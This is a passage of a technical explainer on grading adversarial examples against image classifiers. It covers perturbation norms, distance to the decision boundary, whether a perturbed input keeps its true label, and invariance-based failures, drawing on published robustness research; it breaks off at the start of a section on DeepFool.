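# Measuring how strong an adversarial example is, and sorting adversarial inputs into types

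## What an adversarial example is and what there is to measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer stays the same. In the usual example, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, someone alters the pixels by a small, carefully chosen amount, and the network then gives it a different label even though it looks the same to a person. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness, and spammers were exploiting it years before anyone attacked deep networks this way.

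Adversarial examples vary widely in how alarming they are. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and could switch its answer to any label they chose by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, studied simple linear models that tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Those models can also be fooled, but only by grey smears that any reader would notice. The term "adversarial example" covers both cases, so distinguishing them requires a measurement, and some vocabulary to define it.

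### One drawing

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns one class from a fixed set. In MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that much of the early work used, each image consists of 28 × 28 = 784 grey values, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which the predicted class changes. The true label is the class that some stated reference, usually people, assigns to the input, regardless of what the classifier predicts.

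In a two-dimensional example, the data all lie on a horizontal line at height 1, with one class marked by circles from −3 to −1 and the other by crosses from 1 to 3. The plane extends above and below the line, but there are no data there. The line represents the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface near which researchers assume that natural data lie. This assumption is easy to believe for images of digits, because 784 grey values picked at random look like static and almost never like a 7.

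A vertical decision boundary at 0 separates the circles from the crosses perfectly. So does a much flatter, slanted boundary that crosses the data at the same place, passing just above the circles on the left and just below the crosses on the right. Both boundaries classify every data point the same way, so no test on the data could distinguish them. They differ only for points off the line the data lie on, where a short push upward carries a circle across the slanted boundary but not the vertical one. Tanay and Griffin proposed essentially this picture to explain how two classes can be well separated while every member of each lies close to the boundary.

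The perturbation r is the change added to an input x, and the changed input is x + r. The boundary distance of x is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves x across the decision boundary.

### Distance to a straight boundary, and three ways to measure size

For a linear classifier the distance takes one line of arithmetic. The classifier multiplies each entry of the input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the resulting score w·x + b. The boundary lies where the score is zero. The signed distance from x to it is

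(w·x + b)/‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The slanted line in the drawing has w = (7, 24) and b = −24, so ‖w‖ = √(49 + 576) = 25. The circle at x = (−2, 1) has the score −14 + 24 − 24 = −14 and the signed distance −14/25 = −0.56. The minus sign puts it on the circles' side. From the vertical boundary the same circle is 2 away.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest perturbation for this case as −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖². For the circle, this is about (0.16, 0.54). It is mostly perpendicular to the line of data, with very little of it pointing towards the crosses.

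Euclidean length is only one way to say how large a perturbation is. Carlini and Wagner list three norms in wide use:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single entry. For (0.16, 0.54) it is 0.54.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, here 0.56.
- L0 is the number of entries that differ, here 2. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change.

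Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm. Under L∞, the divisor in the distance formula becomes the sum of the absolute weights, 7 + 24 = 31, so the circle is 14/31 ≈ 0.45 from the boundary, and both entries move by that amount. Under L0, the distance is 1, because changing either entry alone is enough to reach the boundary. Distances under different norms are not comparable, and they differ more as the dimension grows. Shifting every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 is a change of 0.03 in L∞, 1.74 in L2 and 1,024 pixels in L0.

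None of the three norms matches human vision well. Tanay and Griffin point out that L∞ gives a change to one corner pixel the same size as an equal change to every pixel in the image. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best.

A budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation allowed under a stated norm. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In current work on images, the norm is usually L∞. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses 4/255 for ImageNet models, on a random sample of 1,000 images. Robust accuracy describes a model at one budget, and does not measure which of two adversarial examples is closer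 to its original, or how far beyond the budget a perturbation must go before the model misclassifies the inputs it got right.

### The first accounts

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that the network assigns x + r to a chosen wrong class and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. This produced adversarial examples for every image they tried, in every network.

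Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with random noise clearly shows that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. For one small MNIST network, adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled networks with other architectures, and some fooled networks trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost any image, but did not explain how training would produce these pockets.

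Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Suppose every entry of x in a linear score w·x changes by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by εmn, where n is the number of entries and m is the average magnitude of the weights. Each entry changes by only ε, but in high dimensions these small changes can add up to a large change in the score. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. This led them to the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the training loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the changed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

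Tanay and Griffin reject the argument from dimension because the score w·x also grows with n, so the ratio between the change and the score stays the same. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, and the perturbations needed to fool a linear model looked just as conspicuous as before. Their objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the observation that steps along the gradient fool deep networks, which later attacks built on.

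The subject is older than either paper. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work from 2004 on spam filters, which fail when the sender swaps a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. Biggio's group also published gradient attacks on neural networks independently of Szegedy and colleagues. The group came to the problem from security, which partly explains why the two traditions measure different things.

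### The ε that fools 99% of the data

The fast gradient sign method needs a value for ε, the size of the perturbation. Early work usually applied the same ε to every test image and reported the value at which the model misclassified nearly all of them. Tanay and Griffin describe the standard procedure as choosing ε so that the model misclassifies 99% of the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 90% when they tested the method, because on some datasets no ε, however large, made the model misclassify every image.

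A very small ε is easy to interpret because the object in the image clearly stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an ImageNet network's answer with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

When ε is large, the classifier may not have made a mistake at all, as a toy problem from Tanay and Griffin shows. Their images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to separate the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. The usual attack on a black image turns the right half grey, and the image reaches the boundary at mid-grey, after a Euclidean distance of 0.5 × √5000 ≈ 35. If the attack continues, the right half turns white. The attack returns an ε a little over 35, but the classifier has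 made no mistake, because the attack has turned a member of one class into a member of the other.

Image size also distorts ε. In the experiment with enlarged digits, the ε that fooled 99% of the test set was 4.6 at 28 × 28 pixels and 31 at 200 × 200, almost seven times as large. But both values come to about 0.16 when divided by the square root of the number of pixels, and the digits look equally damaged.

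The perturbation size needed to fool a network also depends on the attack. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method needed perturbations as long, on average, as the images to fool the network on 90% of the data. Their own method, which looks for the nearest boundary, needed a fifth of that length. A single ε for a whole dataset is also a poor guide to the perturbation any one input needs. In the drawing, the circles lie between 0.28 and 0.84 from the slanted boundary. An ε that fools nearly all of them has to be close to 0.84, three times what the nearest circle requires.

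### Three things called "strong"

The literature uses the word "strong" for at least three properties, and two of them pull against each other.

One sense of strength is closeness, meaning that an example is strong if it needs little change. Tanay and Griffin use this sense and express it as adversarial strength, an angle between 0 and π/2 that remains meaningful when the perturbations are large.

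Another quantity to measure is confidence. A search for the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the predicted class flips, so the result sits right beside the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, that requires the wrong class to lead every other class by at least κ in the network's raw scores. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with κ = 0, a slight further change may undo the error. A higher κ requires a larger perturbation. In the drawing, the circle must move 0.56 to reach a score of 0 and (14 + 5)/25 = 0.76 to reach a score of +5. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports the same pattern for trained networks, where high-confidence attacks generally use larger perturbations and fool other models more often.

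Whether to prefer minimal or confident adversarial examples depends on the purpose. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) includes minimal perturbation in its definition of an adversarial example. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception, because an attacker who may change an input by a given amount has no reason to stop at the boundary. In their view, minimal examples suit the study of a model's sensitivity and confident ones suit a security test. They also use "attack strength" to mean the size of the change allowed, so a stronger attack is one that may change the input more, which is the opposite of the first sense.

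Confidence is a poor measure of distance. Multiplying w and b by 100 makes every score 100 times larger but doesn't move the boundary. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, similarly inflated a network's raw scores by a factor of roughly 100. The gradients became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the raw scores directly and succeeded every time. Distillation had raised the average Euclidean distance they needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a real gain but a far smaller one than the drop in success rate had suggested.

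That episode concerns the remaining sense of "strong", which describes the attack. A strong attack reliably finds adversarial examples wherever they exist. An attack can give only an upper bound on an input's distance from the boundary, so a weak one makes the input look farther from the boundary, and the model look safer, than they are. The common remedy is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. The variety helps because two attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack's standard output is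 robust accuracy at a chosen budget, so grading a single example takes a further step.

### The order of work

Someone with one changed input, and a model whose weights they can read, can work in this order:

1. Settle the true label. If the change has turned a 3 into a 7, the model that answers "7" is right and there is no adversarial example to grade.
2. Find the distance to the decision boundary under a stated norm, with an attack strong enough that the figure is not inflated.
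3. Scale that distance by the spread of the data. A distance of 0.56 is short when the classes lie 4 apart and long when they lie 0.1 apart.
4. Compute the adversarial strength, which requires the means of the two classes as well as the boundary.
5. Combine the angle with the classifier's error rate to see whether the weakness buys any accuracy.
6. Estimate how far the input lies from the data manifold.
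7. Assign a type from its position relative to the manifold and the boundary together.

Measuring how much of the space around the input the model misclassifies also shows whether the failure is isolated or broad. For text, several of these steps require substitutes because swapping one word for another has no natural Euclidean length.

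## Deciding whether a changed input keeps its true label

An attack stops when the model's output changes, whether or not the true label has changed too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. If the model classified the new image as a 5, anyone who had not checked the label would measure a short distance to the decision boundary, call the example strong, and count the correct classification as an error.

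Checking whether a changed input keeps its true label requires a reference other than the model itself. Researchers use a fixed norm ball, human judges, an idealised labelling function called an oracle, or the generator that produced the data. Each is wrong in some cases, and they can give different answers for the same image.

### What the attacker may change

How much the label check matters depends on what the attacker is free to do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five cases:

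- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it only so slightly that a person can't tell the difference.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. A pirated film with a coloured border is still the film.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for an ordinary input.
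- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spam still has to advertise something, and malware still has to run.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, for instance to unlock a stolen phone.

Only the two kinds of perturbation always start from an original input, whose label the changed input could keep or lose. In the other cases, the attacker can build an input from scratch, which leaves no original from which to measure a boundary distance. Such an input still needs a true label before anyone can call the model's answer wrong.

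Small norm budgets serve as a proxy for changes that people can't see. But many changes that people easily notice also leave the true label the same, so whether a change is visible and whether it alters the label are separate questions.

### A fixed norm ball

Most benchmarks assume that every perturbation within the budget ε preserves the true label. This assumption requires no judges or other extra work, but it fails at commonly used budgets.

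The best evidence comes from CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained what was then the most robust classifier for this benchmark and ran AutoAttack on it. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the images (28%) were invalid, meaning they no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, and the rest showed nothing clear.

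Excluding the invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. People would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming they correctly label every image the model did.

Only three colleagues rated the images, and some of the images were hard to classify even before the attack. Still, every rater did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, so the attack caused much of the difficulty. The 28% figure probably doesn't carry over to ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were easier to fool when the attacked network had first been made robust, apparently because a robust network is fooled only by changes that resemble another class.

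*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect at a perturbation size of 8/255. An audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, saw attacked images and agreed with the attacker's target label. This evidence is informal, since the audience chose from a short list of classes, which makes agreement easier.

A smaller ε would remove some of these cases, but no ε solves the problem. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, a change of Euclidean size 19. When they added random noise of the same size to the original, the bird looked untouched. Any Euclidean limit that allows the noise therefore also allows the pineapple.

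They also prove that replacing the norm with a distance aligned with the true label is as hard as solving the whole classification problem. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example per class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example.

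### Asking people

For photographs, the obvious reference is what people call them. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines the true label as the class that human annotators assign most often. For an attack to count, the original image must have exactly one correct label, and the model must predict it. After the change, the most common human label must stay the same, and the model must predict a different one. The conditions on the original prevent an attacker from getting credit for an image that the model already got wrong, or for moving the model from one correct label to another in a picture that shows two things.

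Their definition also limits how modified the image may look to people on average. They tested six attacks that no norm restricts, three that recolour the image and three that use diffusion models (a kind of image generator). The study's 346 participants noticed the changes made by all six attacks. This result gives little evidence about labels, because a person can see that a bus is a strange colour and still call it a bus. Only the annotators' choice of class matters for settling the true label.

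A study that asks people to label changed inputs needs safeguards against unreliable answers. Fazlija and colleagues screen participants for colour-blindness, check that they understand the task, exclude inattentive ones, and avoid wording that hints at what to look for. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, includes a "cannot tell" option and never shows a participant the same picture at two levels of change. Tramèr and colleagues gave 40 people 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. All of the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified test digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement over the modified digits.

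People aren't a perfect reference for the true label. They disagree, so someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label when 70% of the evaluators agreed on it, and a different threshold would change the decision for some images. Viewing time also matters, because some altered images mislead people who see them briefly but not people who can look for as long as they like. Human labels are also far too slow and expensive to collect at every step of an attack.

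Models did not substitute well for human judges in either study that tried them. GPT-4 recognised 44% of Bartoldson and colleagues' 2,629 images, while the three people averaged about 64%. In SCOOTER, GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images for only four of the six attacks. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a neural network judge may share the weakness under test, so at least a sample of its labels needs checking against people's labels.

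### An oracle

Theoretical work replaces the judges with a function. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017) calls this function the oracle and defines it as the noise-free process that generates a task's true labels. The oracle first turns an input into features, then classifies the features. In this framework, an adversarial example has to meet three conditions: the model's label changes, the oracle's label stays the same, and the original and changed inputs are close together in the oracle's feature space.

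Measuring closeness in the oracle's features is the useful part of this approach. A person reading a digit disregards specks in the background, so specks should add little to the measured distance, however many pixels they cover. But nobody can write down the features people use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the oracle were easy to model, there would be no need to train a classifier.

They answer that some oracles do exist but are slow. To find out whether a PDF file is malicious, one can open it in a virtual machine and watch what it does. People use a learned classifier because it is faster. Running a changed file therefore reveals its true label, and this is much more reliable than asking any panel of judges. For images, the oracle is still human judgment, with the added assumption that people agree.

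An oracle also needs a way to reject an input. In the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025), the true classifier returns 0 for "nonrelevant" inputs, which belong to neither class, such as static in a task about pandas and wombats. An adversarial example must keep its original class, so a change that makes an input nonrelevant doesn't produce one. Petersen and Zech also distinguish the true classifier from the best possible predictor on the data distribution. The distribution may never produce a panda photograph with added noise, but people still see a panda in it. A model can therefore match the true classifier on every input that the distribution produces and still have adversarial examples among the inputs that it doesn't.

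The check is simple arithmetic when the true boundary and the model's boundary are both straight. Moving an input a distance d directly toward the model's boundary brings it closer to the true boundary by at most d times the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries. The input keeps its true label if that amount is less than its original distance from the true boundary. Petersen and Zech prove a version of this.

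In the drawing of circles and crosses, suppose the true label depends only on horizontal position, so the true boundary is the vertical line at 0. The circle at (−2, 1) is 2 from this line and 0.56 from the classifier's slanted boundary. The cosine of the angle between the two boundaries is 7/25 = 0.28, so moving the circle just across the slanted boundary by the shortest path brings it only 0.56 × 0.28 ≈ 0.16 closer to the vertical line. It is still a circle, so the classifier is wrong to call it a cross.

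### A known generator, and errors with an excuse

With artificial data, the true boundary can be known even when it isn't straight. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a task called Squiggles, which is to classify 60 × 60 pixel images of curves by whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they studied most, a list of 1,200 numbers, called the latent code, determines the curve's shape. A program uses the code to compute 100 points along the curve, joins them with straight segments, checks whether any segments cross, and draws the picture. An attack can change either the finished pixels or the latent code. If it changes the code, the program recomputes the true label.

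They trained a standard image network on 66 million curves, never repeating one, and it classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. To estimate how far a curve lies from the true boundary, they looked for the smallest change to its latent code that created or removed a crossing, trying nine sizes from 0.01875 to 4.8. They chose the search direction using a second network, trained on a different family of curves, so that flaws in the network under study would be less likely to affect the search. The distances are upper bounds, since a better search might find a smaller change.

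The network's ordinary mistakes cluster near the true boundary. Of all curves, 6% lay within 0.01875 of it, compared with 53% of the misclassified curves. In many of these, the crossing is hard to spot. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable because the input is hard to classify.

Most adversarial errors can't be explained by closeness to the true boundary. A pixel attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.15 makes changes that are very hard to see, but it cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The curves it succeeded on were no closer to the true boundary than curves in general, and many had a large, obvious crossing.

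When the attack could alter only the latent code, so that every result was a genuine curve (an on-manifold example), accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the errors tended to lie nearer the true boundary than typical curves did. Training with random noise on the pixels had a similar effect. It raised accuracy under the same pixel attack to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes.

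A grader therefore learns less about the model from an image that people found borderline before the attack than from one that everybody recognised at once, even if both needed the same perturbation.

The generator can label only pictures it can generate. Once an attack has altered individual pixels, the picture no longer corresponds to any latent code, so the program has no label for it. Kindermans and Staats then assume the label stays the same because the change is too small to see. This is the norm-ball assumption again, though it is safe at 0.15. Very near the true boundary, however, the program's label can flip when the picture has hardly changed.

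Photographs have no known generator. The noise result also depends on image size. At 120 × 120 pixels, an attack with the same change per pixel lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%.

### When the label changes and the answer does not

If the norm ball is too large, an attacker can change an input's true class while staying inside it. A model that gives the same answer as before is then wrong, but the benchmark counts the answer as robust.

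*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses an oracle to classify changes to an input. A change is "semantic" if it alters the oracle's label and "nuisance" if it doesn't. An ordinary adversarial example is a nuisance change that alters the model's answer, while an invariance-based adversarial example is a semantic change that leaves the model's answer the same.

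Jacobsen and colleagues produced extreme cases with an invertible network, one whose final layer keeps enough information to reconstruct the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the numbers in that layer determine the classification and the rest don't affect it. They combined the 1,000 from one image with the rest from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same result on ResNet-152, a conventional network, so the invertible design isn't the cause. They partly attribute the problem to the standard training loss, which trains a network to use some features that predict the class but not necessarily all of them.

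A grade always applies to a pair of inputs, the original and the changed one, because the same changed input can be either kind of failure depending on the original. Suppose the changed image looks like a dog and the model answers "cat". If the original was a photograph of a cat, the model kept its answer when the true label changed. If the original was a photograph of a dog, the model changed its answer even though the true label stayed the same.

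Tramèr and colleagues add a perturbation budget, ε, to the definition, because otherwise any natural image that the model gets wrong would qualify. If the smallest change that gives an input a different true class has size ε*, a model that keeps its answer for every perturbation up to some ε larger than ε* must be wrong about the changed input. A model that is robust only up to ε* can still be fooled by larger changes that preserve the true label. Where the norm doesn't match human perception, no single ε avoids both problems.

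One experiment on MNIST tested whether small changes to a digit can change the label people give it. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the training digit of another class that came closest after small shifts and rotations, then moved the test digit towards it within a budget that limited the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under each norm. At an L∞ budget of 0.4, the 40 evaluators accepted a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

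A model from earlier work had a proof that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any perturbation of that size. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatic examples, but its labels matched the evaluators' on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which is wrong when the perturbation has changed the digit.

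*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an input's true label but not the model's prediction. Tramèr and colleagues found the same, and the larger the perturbations allowed in training, the less often the model's labels matched people's. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

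Borji studies a related case, in which the image becomes unrecognisable but the model keeps its original answer with almost full confidence. On CIFAR-10, at a Euclidean distance of 16, the attacked model still gave every image its original label, while an independently trained network recognised only 48.5% of them. The human evidence is a pilot with five people, which supports the gap but doesn't measure it well. Adversarial training made no difference. If nobody can tell what an image shows, it has no true label, so Borji seems generous in calling the model's answer correct.

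The cases fit in a small table:

| What people call the changed input | The model's answer changes | The model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | Adversarial example | Correct |
| Another class | Correct if it matches the new class | Reverse failure |
| Nothing recognisable | No true label to compare | Confident answer to a meaningless input |

Only the top left cell holds an input whose adversarial strength is worth computing.

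### Limiting the change along the signal

All of these references judge the changed input after the attack. In *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, Shi and Ding (2019) instead restrict the attack so that it has little effect on the true class. They work with two classes whose true difference is known exactly.

Each class is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. The classes are equally common, and their means are μ and −μ. They differ only in their means, so the signal direction is the direction of μ. Shifting one class by 2‖μ‖ along this direction can turn it into the other, so a classifier's label should change too. The best possible classifier has its boundary midway between the means, perpendicular to the signal direction.

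An (ε, τ)-strong adversarial example of x is an input x + r that the classifier labels differently from x, where the perturbation r has Euclidean length at most ε and its component along the signal direction is at most τ. "Strong" means the definition is stricter and is unrelated to Tanay and Griffin's adversarial strength.

We can derive the error rate in three steps for a linear classifier whose boundary passes midway between the means but whose weight vector makes an angle α (the deviation angle) with the signal direction. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A data point counts as an error if the classifier already gets it wrong or if an allowed perturbation can make it do so.

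1. With no attack, the signed distance of a point from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, follows a normal distribution with mean ‖μ‖cos α and standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when this distance is negative, so the error rate is 1 − Φ(‖μ‖cos α / σ).
2. With a plain budget ε, the attacker moves straight at the boundary and shortens the distance by ε. The error rate becomes 1 − Φ((‖μ‖cos α − ε) / σ).
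3. Under the strong definition, moving straight at the boundary would use up ε cos α along the signal. If this exceeds τ, the attacker does best to spend τ along the signal and the remaining √(ε² − τ²) at right angles to it, in the direction in which the weight vector leans. The distance then shrinks by g = τ cos α + √(ε² − τ²) sin α, and the error rate is 1 − Φ((‖μ‖cos α − g) / σ). If ε cos α is no more than τ, the limit doesn't bind and g = ε.

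Shi and Ding illustrate the definition with data in 361 dimensions, which they display as grey images of 19 × 19 cells. Only the central cell depends on the class, and the other 360 are noise. They set σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 4, ε = 5.7 and τ = 1.2. The budget of 5.7 is small compared with the noise, which alone puts a typical data point about √361 = 19 from its class mean. A random perturbation of length 5.7 is hard to see in the image.

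For the best classifier α is 0, so g is just τ. The three rates are 1 − Φ(4), 1 − Φ(−1.7) and 1 − Φ(2.8). For a classifier turned by 30 degrees, ‖μ‖cos α is 3.46 and g is 1.04 + 2.79 = 3.83. The formulas give:

| Share of data in error | Best classifier | Turned by 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| Plain definition, ε = 5.7 | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Strong definition, ε = 5.7, τ = 1.2 | 0.26% | 64% |

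Under the plain definition, the best possible classifier appears to fail almost completely, even though its boundary is the true boundary. When an attacker pushes an input across that boundary, the input becomes more likely to belong to the other class, so the classifier is right to change its label. To get the error under the plain definition down to 0.26%, the class means would have to be 8.5 from the midpoint instead of 4.

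The two classifiers have nearly the same clean accuracy, but the strong definition separates them. At 30 degrees, most of the attack's progress (2.79 of 3.83) comes from changing cells unrelated to the class. Even with τ = 0, which forbids any change to the central cell, 27% of the data would be in error, compared with 0.003% for the best classifier.

With the limit τ, fewer inputs change their true class, but some still can, because a point that starts within 1.2 of the true boundary can cross it. In this setting, such points and those already on the wrong side make up only 0.26% of the data, so nearly all of the 64% are real mistakes.

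The formulas' predictions also closely matched the rates observed in simulation. Shi and Ding trained linear support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, on 4,000 points and tested them on 1,000, repeating this 1,000 times for each setting. The classifiers were accurate once ‖μ‖/σ passed 2, but they needed a much larger ratio to resist strong adversarial examples. This is because a barely visible ε grows with the square root of the dimension, and g contains ε multiplied by sin α, so in high dimensions a tilt that has almost no effect on accuracy can still severely reduce robustness.

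### Finding a signal direction in real images

The construction depends on knowing the signal direction, and a wrong guess doesn't help. Shi and Ding kept only the ten largest weights of each support vector machine and set the rest to zero. When a single cell carried the class signal, this brought the strong error rate close to the best possible. It failed when they spread the same signal evenly over all 361 cells. The two problems differ only by a rotation of the coordinates, so the method worked in the first case because the assumption that few cells matter was correct there.

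One suggestion for real images is to use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the image is under each of the two classes. The signal direction at an image would be the direction in which this ratio changes fastest. In the Gaussian case, this is the direction of μ.

The definition is reasonable but hard to use. Nobody knows the probability of a photograph under the class "dog", and a trained generative model gives only an estimate, with errors that an attacker could exploit. The direction varies from image to image and can turn along the path of a single perturbation, so a limit on one straight component may miss a change of class that follows a curve. With 1,000 classes, every pair has a separate ratio. An object can also lose its identity in many ways at once, through changes to its outline or texture or because something covers it, and the single number τ has to account for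 all of them.

A usable signal direction would have to distinguish between two changes to a handwritten 1 in Shi and Ding's MNIST example. The first, an attack with a Euclidean length of 2.34, made a network misclassify the digit, though people still see a 1. The second, a slightly smaller perturbation made by hand, altered the digit until a person would no longer call it a 1. Any classifier robust to perturbations of length up to 2.34 has to label both images 1. A person had to look at the images to tell the two cases apart, and for natural images that remains the most dependable way to settle the label.

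## Finding the distance to the decision boundary

Once people have confirmed that the changed input keeps its true label, the next step is to find the distance from the original input to the decision boundary. The adversarial example gives an upper bound on this distance. If a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.9 changed the model's answer, the boundary is at most 0.9 away. It could be much closer, because the attacker may have gone well past the boundary or not taken the shortest direction to it.

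*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the distance to a straight boundary along any direction as the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest path. In the drawing of circles and crosses, the circle at (−2, 1) is 0.56 from the slanted boundary, and the cosine for a horizontal push is 0.28, so the push has to cover 0.56/0.28 = 2. A poor direction lengthens the path far more in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, and a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√3072 = 0.018, so a random push that reaches a straight boundary at all typically travels about 55 times the shortest distance.

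### Exact for a linear model, bracketed for a network

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the exact distance formula for a linear classifier extends to more than two classes. The distance to the boundary with each other class is the predicted class's lead in score divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, and the smallest of these is the distance to the decision boundary. The class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. For example, a lead of 1 with a weight difference of length 2 gives a distance of 0.5, while a lead of 2 with a weight difference of length 10 gives 0.2.

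Deep networks have curved boundaries, and no formula gives the shortest path to them. Some programs find this path exactly by turning the network into a system of logical or linear constraints. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that nobody had shown such methods to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units), a moderate size.

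For larger networks, the practical aim is to find upper and lower bounds on the distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines both. The size of any perturbation that changes the model's answer is an upper bound. A lower bound is a size up to which no perturbation changes the answer, and establishing one requires a proof.

The methods can be tried out on a two-dimensional example. Suppose an input has two entries, u and v, and the model assigns it to class A if uv is below 1 and to class B if uv is above 1. The boundary is the curve uv = 1. From an input at (1, 0), the nearest point on the curve is about (1.38, 0.72), at a distance of 0.82. In a real network, the boundary's location is unknown, so an attack has to approximate the distance using only the scores and gradients at the points it tries.

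### DeepFool

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as if it were linear, takes the shortest step for that linear model, and repeats:

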